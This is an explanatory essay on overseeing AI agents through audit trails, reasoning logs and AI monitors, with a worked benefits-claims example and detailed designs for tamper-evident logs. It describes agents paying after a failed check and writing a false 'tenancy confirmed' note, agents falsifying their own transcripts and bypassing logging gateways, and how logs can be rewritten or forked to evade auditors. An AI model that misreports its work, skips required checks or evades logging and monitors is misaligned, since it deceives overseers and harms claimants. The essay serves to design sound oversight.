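# Automated oversight of AI agents through audit trails and reasoning logs, and keeping the overseer under human control

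## What the records and the overseer are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. An agent can change a file, send a letter or pay a bill, whereas a chatbot using the same model only answers questions and leaves any action to the reader. In automated oversight, other AI systems read the records that agents leave and report on them to someone with authority over the work, such as a regulator, a company board or a legislative committee.

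The need for automated oversight has grown quickly. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or carry out transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools in use between November 2024 and February 2026. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, said in June 2026 that agents were ready for his agency's core work, provided that staff test them constantly and sample what they do in live service (MeriTalk, *SSA AI Chief*).

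In an invented example, a benefits agency uses AI agents to process housing claims. The agency is the operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the agents. The agents complete 100,000 runs a day, where a run is one agent's work on one task, from instruction to result. A legislative committee must check that the agency spends public money lawfully, and it has commissioned an automated overseer to help. The committee is the overseer's principal, which means the overseer works on its behalf and reports to it.

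### One run and its two records

During a run, the agent works by making tool calls. A tool call is a single request to outside software, such as a query, a payment or a file change. The model produces text that names the tool and gives the details, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The model then produces the next step, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer.

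This loop produces two records. The audit trail is the time-ordered record of the agent's instructions, permissions and actions. The reasoning log is the stored text in which the model works through the task before acting. Researchers call that text the chain of thought, and Tekofsky (2025) describes it in *What's your AI thinking?* as a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself. Ordinary software can write the audit trail as requests pass through it, while the model generates every word of the reasoning log.

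Suppose a tenant's rent has gone up from 640 to 710 a month, and her benefit covers all of it. She uploads her new tenancy agreement and asks for the increase. Agency rules require an agent to confirm the tenancy in the landlord register before paying. An agent is told to update the claim, pay any arrears and close the case the same day.

| Time | Audit trail | Reasoning log |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Instruction; permission to read claims, query the register, edit awards and pay up to 500 | Rent change. Need the claim, the agreement and the register. |
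| 09:14:09 | Query to claims database; result: award of 640 | Matches the old rent. |
| 09:14:20 | Request for uploaded agreement; result: rent of 710, starting two months ago | 70 more a month, two months owed, so 140. |
| 09:14:31 | Query to landlord register; result: no match | New tenancies often appear late. The agreement looks genuine and the case must close today. Treat as confirmed. |
| 09:14:40 | Change of award to 710 | Now the arrears. |
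| 09:14:46 | Payment of 140 | Paid. Write the closing note. |
| 09:14:51 | Closing note: "Tenancy confirmed, arrears paid" | (no entry) |

An officer who opened the case file would find only the closing note, which is false. The audit trail shows that a payment followed a failed check, but not why. A software fault or a misread result could have left the same seven entries. According to the reasoning log, the agent guessed under a deadline. An investigator who reads this can look for other cases in which the register was out of date. How far to believe such a log is a separate question, and the log alone could never prove that 140 left the agency's account.

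No single action in the audit trail broke a permission. The agent was allowed to query the register, edit the award and pay 140; the fault was paying after the register returned that answer. The entries would be nearly useless here without their order. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for agent audit trails, treats the sequence of actions, rather than any single action, as the unit of harm. It counts any discrete step as an action, whether a tool call, an approval, a delegation or a change to outside data.

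Engineers do not always keep the audit trail and the reasoning log apart. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, puts everything from the user's request to the final response into one "execution trace", with reasoning text "when available". Separating them is still useful because one can disappear while the other survives. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, treats the chain of thought and external actions as distinct things to observe, alongside a model's internal computations and the messages between agents. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that models which reasoned entirely inside their internal state would leave no chain of thought to read. An audit trail would still record their payments.

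### Why people cannot read everything

If a person needs ten minutes to read the records of one run, reading the records of the agency's 100,000 daily runs would take about 16,700 hours. That would require roughly 2,080 people reading eight hours a day without a break. Ten minutes is a guess, but even at one minute a run the committee would need more than 200 full-time readers, and one minute is hardly enough to notice that a payment came after a failed query.

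Reading a random sample helps with some of this. Ten readers who spend ten minutes on each run can read 480 runs a day, just under half a percent of the total. If 5% of all runs skipped a check, the readers would see about 24 of them each day, and the committee would soon know. If only ten runs a day went badly wrong, the readers would see one about every three weeks. A random sample of that size is therefore a poor way to find rare and serious misconduct, which the committee most wants to hear about.

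Real agencies already operate at similar ratios. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services process 4 to 5 million claims a day with roughly 500 fraud investigators, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per investigator per day. The centres run about 250 AI models daily to flag suspicious billing, and investigators spend their time on the riskiest cases. The claims are bills rather than agents' runs, so only the volume is comparable.

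The equivalent for agents is a monitor, software that reads records and flags suspect runs, usually with the help of a language model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that using a language model for this is now common. The model may read the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. Reading both may help because the reasoning may show intent before the agent acts on it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and UK AISI, recommends the method but acknowledges that, like every other known method, it misses some misbehaviour.

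Monitorability is how reliably an observer can detect misconduct by an AI system from its actions, reasoning and other evidence. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also includes plain mistakes in the definition. That seems right for a benefits agency, because the payment was improper even if the tenant's agent meant no harm.

### From the agent to the committee

A flag changes nothing until it reaches someone who can act on it. The overseer is therefore the whole automated system: the monitor, its reporting channel and any power it has to intervene. The full chain runs from the agent to the record, the monitor, the report, the principal and the intervention, and the tenant's payment could escape oversight at any step.

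If the agent uses a tool that isn't connected to the logging software, the later links receive no record of that use. If the entry for the failed register query is missing, the remaining entries make the payment look proper. Deleting entries later has the same effect, so tamper-evident logs are designed to let a reader detect any change or removal. Gaps can also arise without ill will because, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out, the data are often spread across several companies that do not share them.

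A monitor with complete records may still pass the bad run as harmless. Or it may flag so many harmless runs that the bad one goes unnoticed. The share of harmless runs that it flags is its false alarm rate. A correct flag can then get lost in the reporting, for instance when someone summarizes the problem as "minor verification issues" or when the report goes to the managers whose agents caused the trouble. The committee may leave a clear report unread until the recess is over. It may also read the report at once and find that it has no means of halting payments.

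Speed matters at that last link. Srikumar and Nguyen write that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The benefits agency's agents complete about 8,300 runs in two hours if they work round the clock.

Each link depends on the one before it, so modest weaknesses multiply. Suppose that the records are complete for 95% of bad runs, the monitor flags 80% of those, 90% of the flags reach the committee in a form it understands, and the committee acts in time on 90% of these. Then the share of bad runs corrected is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.62. More than a third go uncorrected, even though each link works at least 80% of the time. These rates are made up, and real ones would vary with the type of misconduct, but they would multiply in the same way.

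Most of these failures also produce no warning. A week without reports could mean that the agents behaved well, that the logging software broke, that the monitor missed everything or that somebody blocked the channel. The committee would see the same empty inbox in every case, so it cannot rely on incoming reports to find out whether the chain works.

### A second agent to watch

Economists described the committee's difficulty, which they call the principal–agent problem, long before there were AI agents. One party (the principal) hands work to another (the agent) whose interests or information differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully see. The agent can be an employee, a contractor or a piece of software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 account of the problem to AI. In their account, delegation has three costs.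 The principal pays for monitoring, the agent's side pays for "bonding" (constraints placed on the agent in advance), and some loss remains after both because the agent's decisions still differ from what the principal would have chosen.

The theory applies even to software with no evident wish to shirk, because it requires only a divergence between principal and agent, which a badly written instruction can produce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. The tenant's agent, told to close the case the same day, did something very similar. Divergence can also be deliberate, as Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers and deployers may steer agents to favor them over users.

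Before the agency deploys an agent, the committee cannot see what tendencies training has left in the model, and afterwards it cannot see what the agent does in each run. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses economists' terms for these problems, calling the first adverse selection (hidden information) and the second moral hazard (hidden action).

Some of the usual remedies work poorly for AI agents. Employers reward and punish people, but a bonus or a fine has no obvious effect on a program. The law requires human agents to disclose what matters to their principals, but the legal scholar Noam Kolt observes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent "knows". Oversight therefore has to rely mostly on constraints and monitoring. The agency should probably write rules into software where it can. For example,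 a payment system that refused any transfer without a register match would have stopped the tenant's 140. Srikumar and Nguyen note that such limits cannot fully replace monitoring, because they work only against failures somebody predicted.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) stresses that monitoring must produce something the principal can understand as well as observe. A committee of legislators cannot make sense of a million log entries, so it delegates the reading to an overseer. The overseer is a second agent, and the committee cannot see whether it read the runs with care. If the committee told it to report "serious" problems, the overseer will apply some meaning of "serious" that the committee never wrote down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to set one frontier AI agent to monitor another,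 so the overseer may well share weaknesses with the agent it monitors.

A third system to watch the overseer would itself need watching. But an overseer does reduce the committee's work to an amount that people can do. Reading fifty reports a day at ten minutes each takes one person a little over eight hours, compared with 16,700 hours for the runs themselves, and a few more readers could check a sample of the runs that the overseer let pass. Whether that is enough depends on how good the overseer is, which the committee has to establish without relying on what the overseer reports about itself.

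The arrangement depends on whether the committee can rely on the overseer to notice and report misconduct, and whether people can limit the overseer and turn it off. The second condition matters even if the first is met, because an overseer with the power to suspend agents could stop housing payments to thousands of tenants by mistake. Switching the overseer off may also stop the payments if the agency has made its agents fail-closed, meaning that they stop when the overseer stops. If they are fail-open, they keep running unwatched. The overseer should also be corrigible, the researchers' term for a system that does not resist correction or shutdown by those entitled to order it. Agencies seem to be behind in practice. *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, a trade-press article from PYMNTS, reports that more than half of US federal agencies are planning pilots of AI agents, while fewer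 than a third have a documented procedure for switching one off.

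## Deciding what each record must contain

The tenant's audit trail showed that a payment followed a failed check, but it left several explanations open. An investigator can rule some of them out only if the logging software saved the right details at the time. Nobody can add a missing field afterwards, so the agency must work out in advance what the committee is likely to ask.

### The fields of one record

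A fuller record of the payment of 140, the sixth event in the tenant's run, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and event | Run 20418, event 6, follows event 5 | Where the action belongs |
| Agent | Housing agent 12, claims team | Who is responsible for it |
| Model | Requested: Model A. Reported by provider: Model A, March build | Whether other runs share the fault |
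| Instruction | "Update claim, pay arrears, close today", from the claims team manager | What the agent was asked to do, and by whom |
| Permissions | Read claims, query register, edit awards, pay up to 500 | Whether the action was allowed |
| Retrieved data | Award 640; rent 710; register: no match | What information the agent had |
| Tool call | Pay 140 on claim 5521; result: accepted | What happened |
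| Reasoning text | Stored separately; includes "Treat as confirmed" | Why, by the model's own account |
| Approvals and overrides | Payment limit: passed. Human approval: none required | Whether anyone checked |
| Errors | None; register online at event 4 | Whether a software fault is to blame |

The agent needs its own identity. If all the agency's agents share one account on the payment system, the investigator can trace the payment to that account but not to the agent that made it.

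The model appears twice in the record because the name an operator requests may not always refer to the same underlying model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing agents, therefore records both the requested name and the name the provider reports. If improper payments jump on Tuesday and the reported version changed Monday night, the committee knows which runs to recheck. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds hashes of the agent's program and of the tools and add-ons it loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it changes whenever the file does.

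Each record should contain the instruction word for word and the name of whoever issued it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this field as the link between an action and a purpose that a human approved. The wording matters a good deal in the tenant's case, because the agent cited the same-day deadline in its reasoning as a reason for skipping the check. If hundreds of agents received the same line, the manager who wrote it should have to explain it.

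Each record must contain the permissions and retrieved data as they stood at the moment of the call. If the landlord register adds the tenancy ten days later, an investigator who queries it then will find the tenancy and see nothing wrong with the payment. Only the saved result, "no match", shows that the agent paid without confirmation.

The record of a tool call needs the result as well as the details of the call, since a request to pay 140 does not prove that any money moved. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes software that writes one entry before each action and another if the action fails. The record also needs an errors field, because "no match" means the tenancy was not listed only if the register was working. If the register was offline, the result does not show whether the tenancy was listed.

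Sources disagree about whether the record should include the agent's reasoning text. Yu includes the reasoning chain so that the record covers why the agent acted as well as what it did. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves out raw reasoning because it varies between providers and model versions, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be something a provider's contract forbids logging. These are good reasons to keep the text apart from the main record, under tighter access. They seem weaker as reasons for a public agency to discard it, because the tenant's case would have remained unexplained without the reasoning log. An agency can also negotiate the right to keep the text before it signs the contract.

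For human approvals, *Agent Flight Recorder* stores who approved, when, and the exact prompt the approver saw. An officer who clicked "yes" on "Tenancy confirmed, pay 140?" approved a false statement, and the record should show that she never saw the failed query. The proposal also logs which automatic rules checked an action, the result of each check, and which version of the rules applied. The record should also include overrides, because a rule that officers override every day is probably a bad one.

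The closing note in the tenant's file read "Tenancy confirmed". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that any statement of verification name the validator, the source of the evidence and how independent the validator was of the agent that acted. Under that rule, the note would have had to read "confirmed by the paying agent, from the tenant's own upload", which would have alerted most readers.

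An agency should not assume that the software it buys records all this. Yu examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with about 200 source files and 35 tools, and found no structured audit trail of actions. ZeroClaw had a shared component for reporting events, but 68 files bypassed it and wrote log messages directly. Other frameworks may do better.

### Who has to do the recording

A report from a May 2026 meeting of researchers, AI companies and government bodies in Singapore sets out ten principles for managing agents. One is auditability, which means authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

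The report assigns agent developers the task of building the logging software, which should capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Deployers, such as the benefits agency, should adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, software called the orchestration layer hands out tasks and passes results between them. Whoever runs it must keep the audit trails consistent across agents and organisations.

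The guidance on auditability assigns no tasks to the companies that make the underlying models, although they often hold the reasoning text and know when a model has changed. Under a separate principle on identity, they should signal material changes. The agency would be wise to cover both the reasoning text and model changes in its contracts.

### When several agents share the work

Suppose the agency now splits the tenant's case among three agents. A coordinator takes the instruction, a checking agent queries the register, and a payment agent sends the money. The checking agent reports "not yet listed, probably late". The coordinator shortens this to "tenancy confirmed" and passes it to the payment agent, which pays.

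*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), explains that no single log holds the whole chain behind a decision. The planning and discussion are spread across many agents' contexts (the text each model has in front of it) and the handoffs between them. Each log can therefore look fine on its own. The payment agent's log shows that it received a confirmation and paid an amount within its limit. The checking agent's log shows nothing wrong either, and the coordinator's log may contain nothing more alarming than a summary.

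Sorting all the logs by time would not help much. At 100,000 runs a day, the agency starts about 70 every minute, so entries from dozens of unrelated cases would separate the failed query from the payment.

The usual remedy is to give every event three identifiers: one for the run, which all the agents share; one for the event itself; and one for its parent, the event that led to it.

| Event | Parent | Agent | What happened |
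|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | none | Coordinator | Received the instruction |
| B1 | A1 | Checking agent | Queried register: no match |
| B2 | B1 | Checking agent | Reported "not yet listed, probably late" |
| A2 | B2 | Coordinator | Wrote "tenancy confirmed" |
| C1 | A2 | Payment agent | Paid 140 |

An investigator starts at C1 and follows the parents upwards. She reaches A2, compares it with B2 and finds where "probably late" turned into "confirmed". The search takes two steps, and she doesn't have to guess about timing.

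In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the record of a delegated action also includes the identity of the requesting agent, a hash of the parent event in that agent's log and the scope of the authority that agent passed on. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry that links each tool call to a session, a plan and the permission token that authorised it. With such entries, the agency could list every payment made under a permission it later found to be too broad.

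Decisions often have several parents, because a coordinator may combine a register check, a rent calculation and an earlier case note in one step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies these provenance links as the part of a log that takes the most resources to record and search at scale. The chain also breaks wherever an agent fails to pass the identifiers on, which is most likely when the next agent belongs to another organisation. Ordinary software should attach the identifiers, since a language model may drop or garble one when copying them.

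Even a complete chain can be hard to read. Reid and colleagues recommend that every handoff include a short, readable summary of the objective, the sender, the receiver, the delegated task and the relevant context. They also suggest testing the logs directly by asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why in a sample of finished workflows, then measuring their accuracy and speed. The committee would learn more about its logs from this test than from counting the fields in them.

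### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider (the company that supplies the system) and by the deployer.

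The article is much vaguer about content. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A log that omits the reasoning text or the prompt an approver saw might well comply. The agency would therefore be including most of the sample record above by choice.

The rules on retention are more specific. The EU AI Act requires both providers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*) and deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*, paragraph 6) to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

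If the agency kept its logs only for the six-month minimum, a committee reviewing the year's accounts in January would find nothing from before July. The committee could cite the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" to argue for longer retention, and it should probably settle the period in advance. The words "under their control" are another weakness, because neither article may cover reasoning text stored only on the servers of a model company that is not the provider or deployer of the benefits system.

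None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026, postponed them from their original date of 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products under EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. A system that decides housing claims would most likely have the earlier deadline.

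US agencies must already compile an administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons that a court examines when someone challenges a decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" whenever an agency adopts an AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The proposal builds on existing federal guidance and could apply widely, since federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI.

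The Dossier would describe what the system does, how much discretion its human reviewers have, and how much they use. It would cover the sources of the data, measured performance (including differences between groups of people), adversarial testing, the monitoring plan, and what anyone can reconstruct about individual decisions. It would also contain a change log, the names of responsible officials, and the terms agreed with vendors. High-stakes systems would need more detail than low-stakes ones, and people challenging a decision in court could point to gaps in the file.

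The AI Act's logs record events while a system runs, whereas the Dossier documents the system itself, and the committee needs both. The committee learns from the log that the March build of Model A made the tenant's payment, and it could learn from the Dossier whether anyone had tested that build on claims with a missing register entry. The model-version field connects the two, which is another reason to record the version the provider reports as well as the one the agency requested.

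Caputo would also treat an update as a change of policy if it materially alters outcomes, the factors behind them, the treatment of different groups or the basic design of the system. The agency would then have to update the Dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. An update that made agents more willing to treat missing tenancies as confirmed would surely qualify, even if no written rule had changed.

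### What it costs to record more

Storage is the most obvious burden of keeping full records, and probably the smallest. If the full record of each run is 200 kilobytes of text, the agency produces 20 gigabytes a day, or about 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive.

Careless design can multiply that figure. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* saves the complete context before every call to the model, so that a researcher can see exactly what the agent was given. But the context grows during the run. If each step adds one unit of text, saving the whole context at each of *n* steps takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units of storage instead of *n*. That is 28 units instead of 7 for seven steps, and 5,050 instead of 100 for a hundred steps. The agency can avoid most of this duplication by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash.

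Processing costs more than storage. Srikumar and Nguyen take the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up clients, and argue that retaining and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical. The benefits agency's 20 gigabytes a day is roughly 5 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, having a monitor read everything once would cost $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year.

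Personal data is the harder problem. The tenant's record contains her rent, landlord and award, and other claimants' records would include illnesses and debts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log is a high-value target because it may contain the full task, intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of access credentials. Six months of full logs would put about 18 million runs like hers in one place, combining data that the agency otherwise holds in separate systems, and a thief might find them more useful than the claims database.

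The agency can reduce this risk by storing less, for example by keeping a hash of the tenancy agreement in the log and leaving the document in the claims system. An investigator could then prove which file the agent read, if the original still exists. But hashes protect short values poorly, because anyone can hash every plausible rent and look for a match. If the agency redacts the amounts instead, a monitor can't notice when one of them is wrong.

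Restricting who sees what avoids some of these trade-offs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes different views of the same record. Auditors would see rule versions, permissions, model versions and overrides. The tenant would see only the action that concerned her, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and how to seek a remedy. The committee rarely needs names, so its staff could work from records with the names removed and request them case by case.

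Trade secrets raise a similar conflict, because vendors may object to disclosing reasoning text, internal instructions or test results. Caputo would require the agency to state what is unavailable and why, so a court can judge whether the secrecy is justified. The information would still be missing, but the committee would learn of the gap before an incident.

### Full, sampled or tiered logging

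These costs give operators a reason to record only some of what happens. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network security has done this, with methods that log, for example, one data packet in every thousand. Sampling works for heavy network traffic because an attack often involves many packets, and a sample will include a few of them.

Improper payments are different, because a sample misses most of the rare and serious cases. Readers who check only a sample of the records can go back to the rest later, but they cannot recover a run that the agency never logged. If the agency logged one run in a thousand and the tenant or her landlord complained, there would be a 99.9% chance that it had no record of her case.

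Srikumar and Nguyen recommend detailed logs for high-stakes work and lighter ones for other work. The agency might keep a short record of every run, with the identifiers, the model version, the tool calls and their results. It might then add the full context and reasoning text for any run that changes an award or moves money. If one run in ten gets this fuller record, and the short record takes 5 kilobytes, the daily total falls from 20 gigabytes to about 2.5. The agency would still have some record for every complaint, and a full one for complaints about money.

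The weakness of tiering is that somebody must judge the risk in advance. A run may begin as a change of address and end with a payment, or a refusal that looked routine may turn out to have left a family homeless. The logging software can handle the first case by holding everything until the run ends and then selecting what to keep. For the second, the agency could keep full records of all runs for a month or two, long enough for most complaints to arrive, and then trim the low-risk ones.

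That plan may conflict with the AI Act once its duties apply. Article 26(6) covers the logs that a system automatically generates, so on a plain reading an agency would breach it by deleting detailed logs after a month, but not by never generating them. The agency should get legal advice on whether reasoning text and saved context count as "logs" before it sets its deletion schedule.

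## Keeping the records complete and unaltered

A full record helps the committee only if nobody could have altered it unnoticed. An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it. Investigators at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated from a July 2026 incident. The agency's managers also have a reason to alter the log, since they could avoid an awkward hearing by deleting the failed register query. So neither the agent nor its operator should be the only keeper of the log.

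A May 2026 draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, addresses the first of these dangers. The platform that operates the log signs each entry with a key the agent does not hold, so the agent cannot forge its own trail. But if the benefits agency runs that platform, it can still sign false entries. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that an organisation using an AI system cannot be the only judge of the system's safety, and that an outside supervisor should hold the evidence. They are writing about the decisions of people at AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to agents' logs.

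### Where the recorder sits

The recorder belongs between the agent and its tools, because every tool call must pass through that point to take effect. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate computer for which the agent has no credentials. The agent's software sends each tool call to the gateway, which identifies the user behind it, checks the permissions, logs the decision and returns "allow" or "deny". The check takes at most 0.03 milliseconds.

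By default, this gateway only checks whether a call is permitted. The agent's own software then carries out the call, so the gateway's log lacks the result. An optional mode suits an audit trail better because the gateway forwards permitted calls to the tool and can also record the reply.

A gateway cannot record actions that go around it, and Kodathala saw this happen in tests with two agent systems. The agency should therefore switch off any tools that duplicate the gateway's and block other outgoing connections. It should also keep the login credentials in the gateway. If the payment system accepts only those credentials, an agent that goes around the gateway cannot log in.

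The reasoning text needs a second recorder because it passes between the model and the agent's software and never reaches the tools. That recorder can store the text with tighter access controls and put only its hash in the main log. An investigator who later obtains the text can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it.

### Chaining the records

A well-placed recorder still produces an ordinary file, which an administrator can edit. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including the previous record's hash in the calculation of the next one:

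`h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)`

Here r_i is the record at position i, H is the hash function, and h_(i-1) is the hash of the previous record. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and every earlier one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, but the example below uses invented hashes of four characters.

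| Position | Original record | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after an edit to record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Award on file: 640 | H(0000, r₁) = 4e7a | 4e7a |
| 2 | Register query: no match | H(4e7a, r₂) = b91c | 5f20 |
| 3 | Payment of 140 | H(b91c, r₃) = 07d5 | c3e8 |

Suppose somebody changes "no match" to "match" in the second record. An auditor who recomputes the chain still gets 4e7a for the first record, but gets 5f20 instead of b91c for the second. If the person who made the change also overwrote the stored b91c with 5f20, the third hash would come out as c3e8, but the log would still have 07d5. Deleting a record or swapping two records causes the same kind of mismatch.

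To hide the edit, the editor has to replace every hash from the second record to the end of the log. That is easy, because computing a hash is fast and requires no secret.

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested this type of chain by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed them at the last event because each event's hash is stored in the next event, and the last event has none after it. The 90% detection rate reflects the choice of positions, and a test of all 10,000 would presumably have missed only the last. The chain also detected none of the forked histories, in which someone rebuilds the log from some point onward with new hashes. This result is more worrying because an agency that wanted to hide a payment would rebuild the log rather than leave broken hashes behind.

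### Shorter proofs from a tree of hashes

Hash chains are also slow to check, because to confirm one record an auditor has to work through every record after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that confirming a random event in a log of 80 million events could take 800 megabytes of data. Their Merkle tree design needed 3 kilobytes.

To build a Merkle tree, the software hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. The seven entries in the tenant's audit trail give this tree:

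```
                 root
              /        \
           P              Q
         /   \          /   \
       A       B      C       7
      / \     / \    / \
     1   2   3   4  5   6
```

Each number stands for the hash of that entry, and each letter for the hash of the two items below it, so A = H(1, 2) and P = H(A, B).

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the tree. An investigator who has the root and entry 4, the failed register query, asks the agency for hashes 3, A and Q. She hashes the entry and combines the result with 3 to get B, then B with A to get P, and P with Q to get a root. If this root matches the one she already had, entry 4 is in the log exactly as she has it. She can check this without reading any other entry. The agency could not invent hashes to fit a false entry, because finding inputs that produce a chosen hash is practically impossible.

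Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a proof for *n* records needs about log₂ *n* hashes. A proof for a million records needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. If each of the agency's runs leaves seven records, the agency writes 700,000 records a day and about 256 million a year. A proof for the whole year needs 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

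A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains every entry from an earlier version, in the same order. Suppose the investigator saved the root, P, when the log had four entries. After the seventh entry, the agency gives her the new root and the hash Q. She computes H(P, Q), and if it equals the new root, the first four entries have not changed.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling use a seven-entry tree of the same shape in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which specifies public logs of website security certificates. They note that the method would work for any kind of data. Most consistency proofs are a little longer than the one above. For example, the proof for a log that grows from three entries to seven contains four hashes. For a log of *n* records, the maximum is log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one, or 21 hashes for a million records.

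### Why someone outside must hold the root

All these checks depend on a root that somebody saved earlier. If the agency holds the records, the hashes and the only copies of the old roots, it can change "no match" to "match", recompute the hashes and the root, and give the committee a log that passes every check. A digital signature from the agency would not help, because the agency can sign the new root too. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the party keeping the log is untrustworthy, and say that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody outside audits it.

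The agency should therefore send each new root to an outside witness. A 2026 draft circulated through the IETF defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that receives signed summaries of the log, checks each against the earlier ones, and keeps or countersigns them. The legislature's audit office could do this for the committee. If the agency sent one root a minute, the office would receive 46 kilobytes of hashes a day and could not read any tenant's details from them.

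The agency can still rewrite any records it has made since it last lodged a root, so the interval between roots matters. At about eight new records a second, it could rewrite roughly 490 records if it lodges a root every minute and 29,000 if it does so every hour. It might also delay a root while it alters records, a risk that *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges in its own design. The audit office therefore needs an alarm for late roots as well as inconsistent ones.

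A dishonest operator could also show different versions of the log to different readers, as Laurie and colleagues warn. The agency might lodge the root of one version with the legislature and show a court another. If the audit office publishes the roots it receives, the court can compare them with the root of the version it was shown. A second witness, such as the national auditor, would also make it harder to put pressure on the first.

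Roots cannot restore lost records. If the agency deletes its files, the audit office can prove that a log existed but not what was in it, so somebody outside the agency should also hold an encrypted copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the other events. But the software derives those keys from one key for the whole batch, and anyone who obtains that key by court order or theft can read every event in the batch.

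The duty to delete personal data need not conflict with keeping a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, because the hashes can remain after the data is deleted. Kodathala's system erases a person's encrypted content but leaves the rows and their hashes in place, which keeps the chain intact. Crosby and Wallach describe a tree from which an operator can remove old events under agreed rules and still prove that it removed no others. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that jurisdictions differ on whether destroying encryption keys counts as erasure under data protection law, so the agency's lawyers would need to approve the method.

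### Events that never reached the log

Hashes protect only the events that the recorder receives. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If someone deletes a whole batch of events, the next batch no longer matches the one before it, but an event suppressed before it enters a batch leaves no trace in the log.

Sequence numbers can reveal some missing records. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes that a gateway number each event as it records it. If the log then jumps from event 41 to event 43, event 42 was lost or removed. But a payment that bypassed the gateway would never have received a number, so it would leave no gap in the sequence.

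To find such a payment, the audit office needs a list of events from a source that the agency does not control. Brömme makes an independent list of expected events a condition for any completeness check. Several outside bodies already keep suitable records for their own purposes:

| Outside record | What the office compares it with | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's list of payments | Payment calls in the log | Money that moved without a log entry | Actions that move no money, such as reading a claimant's file |
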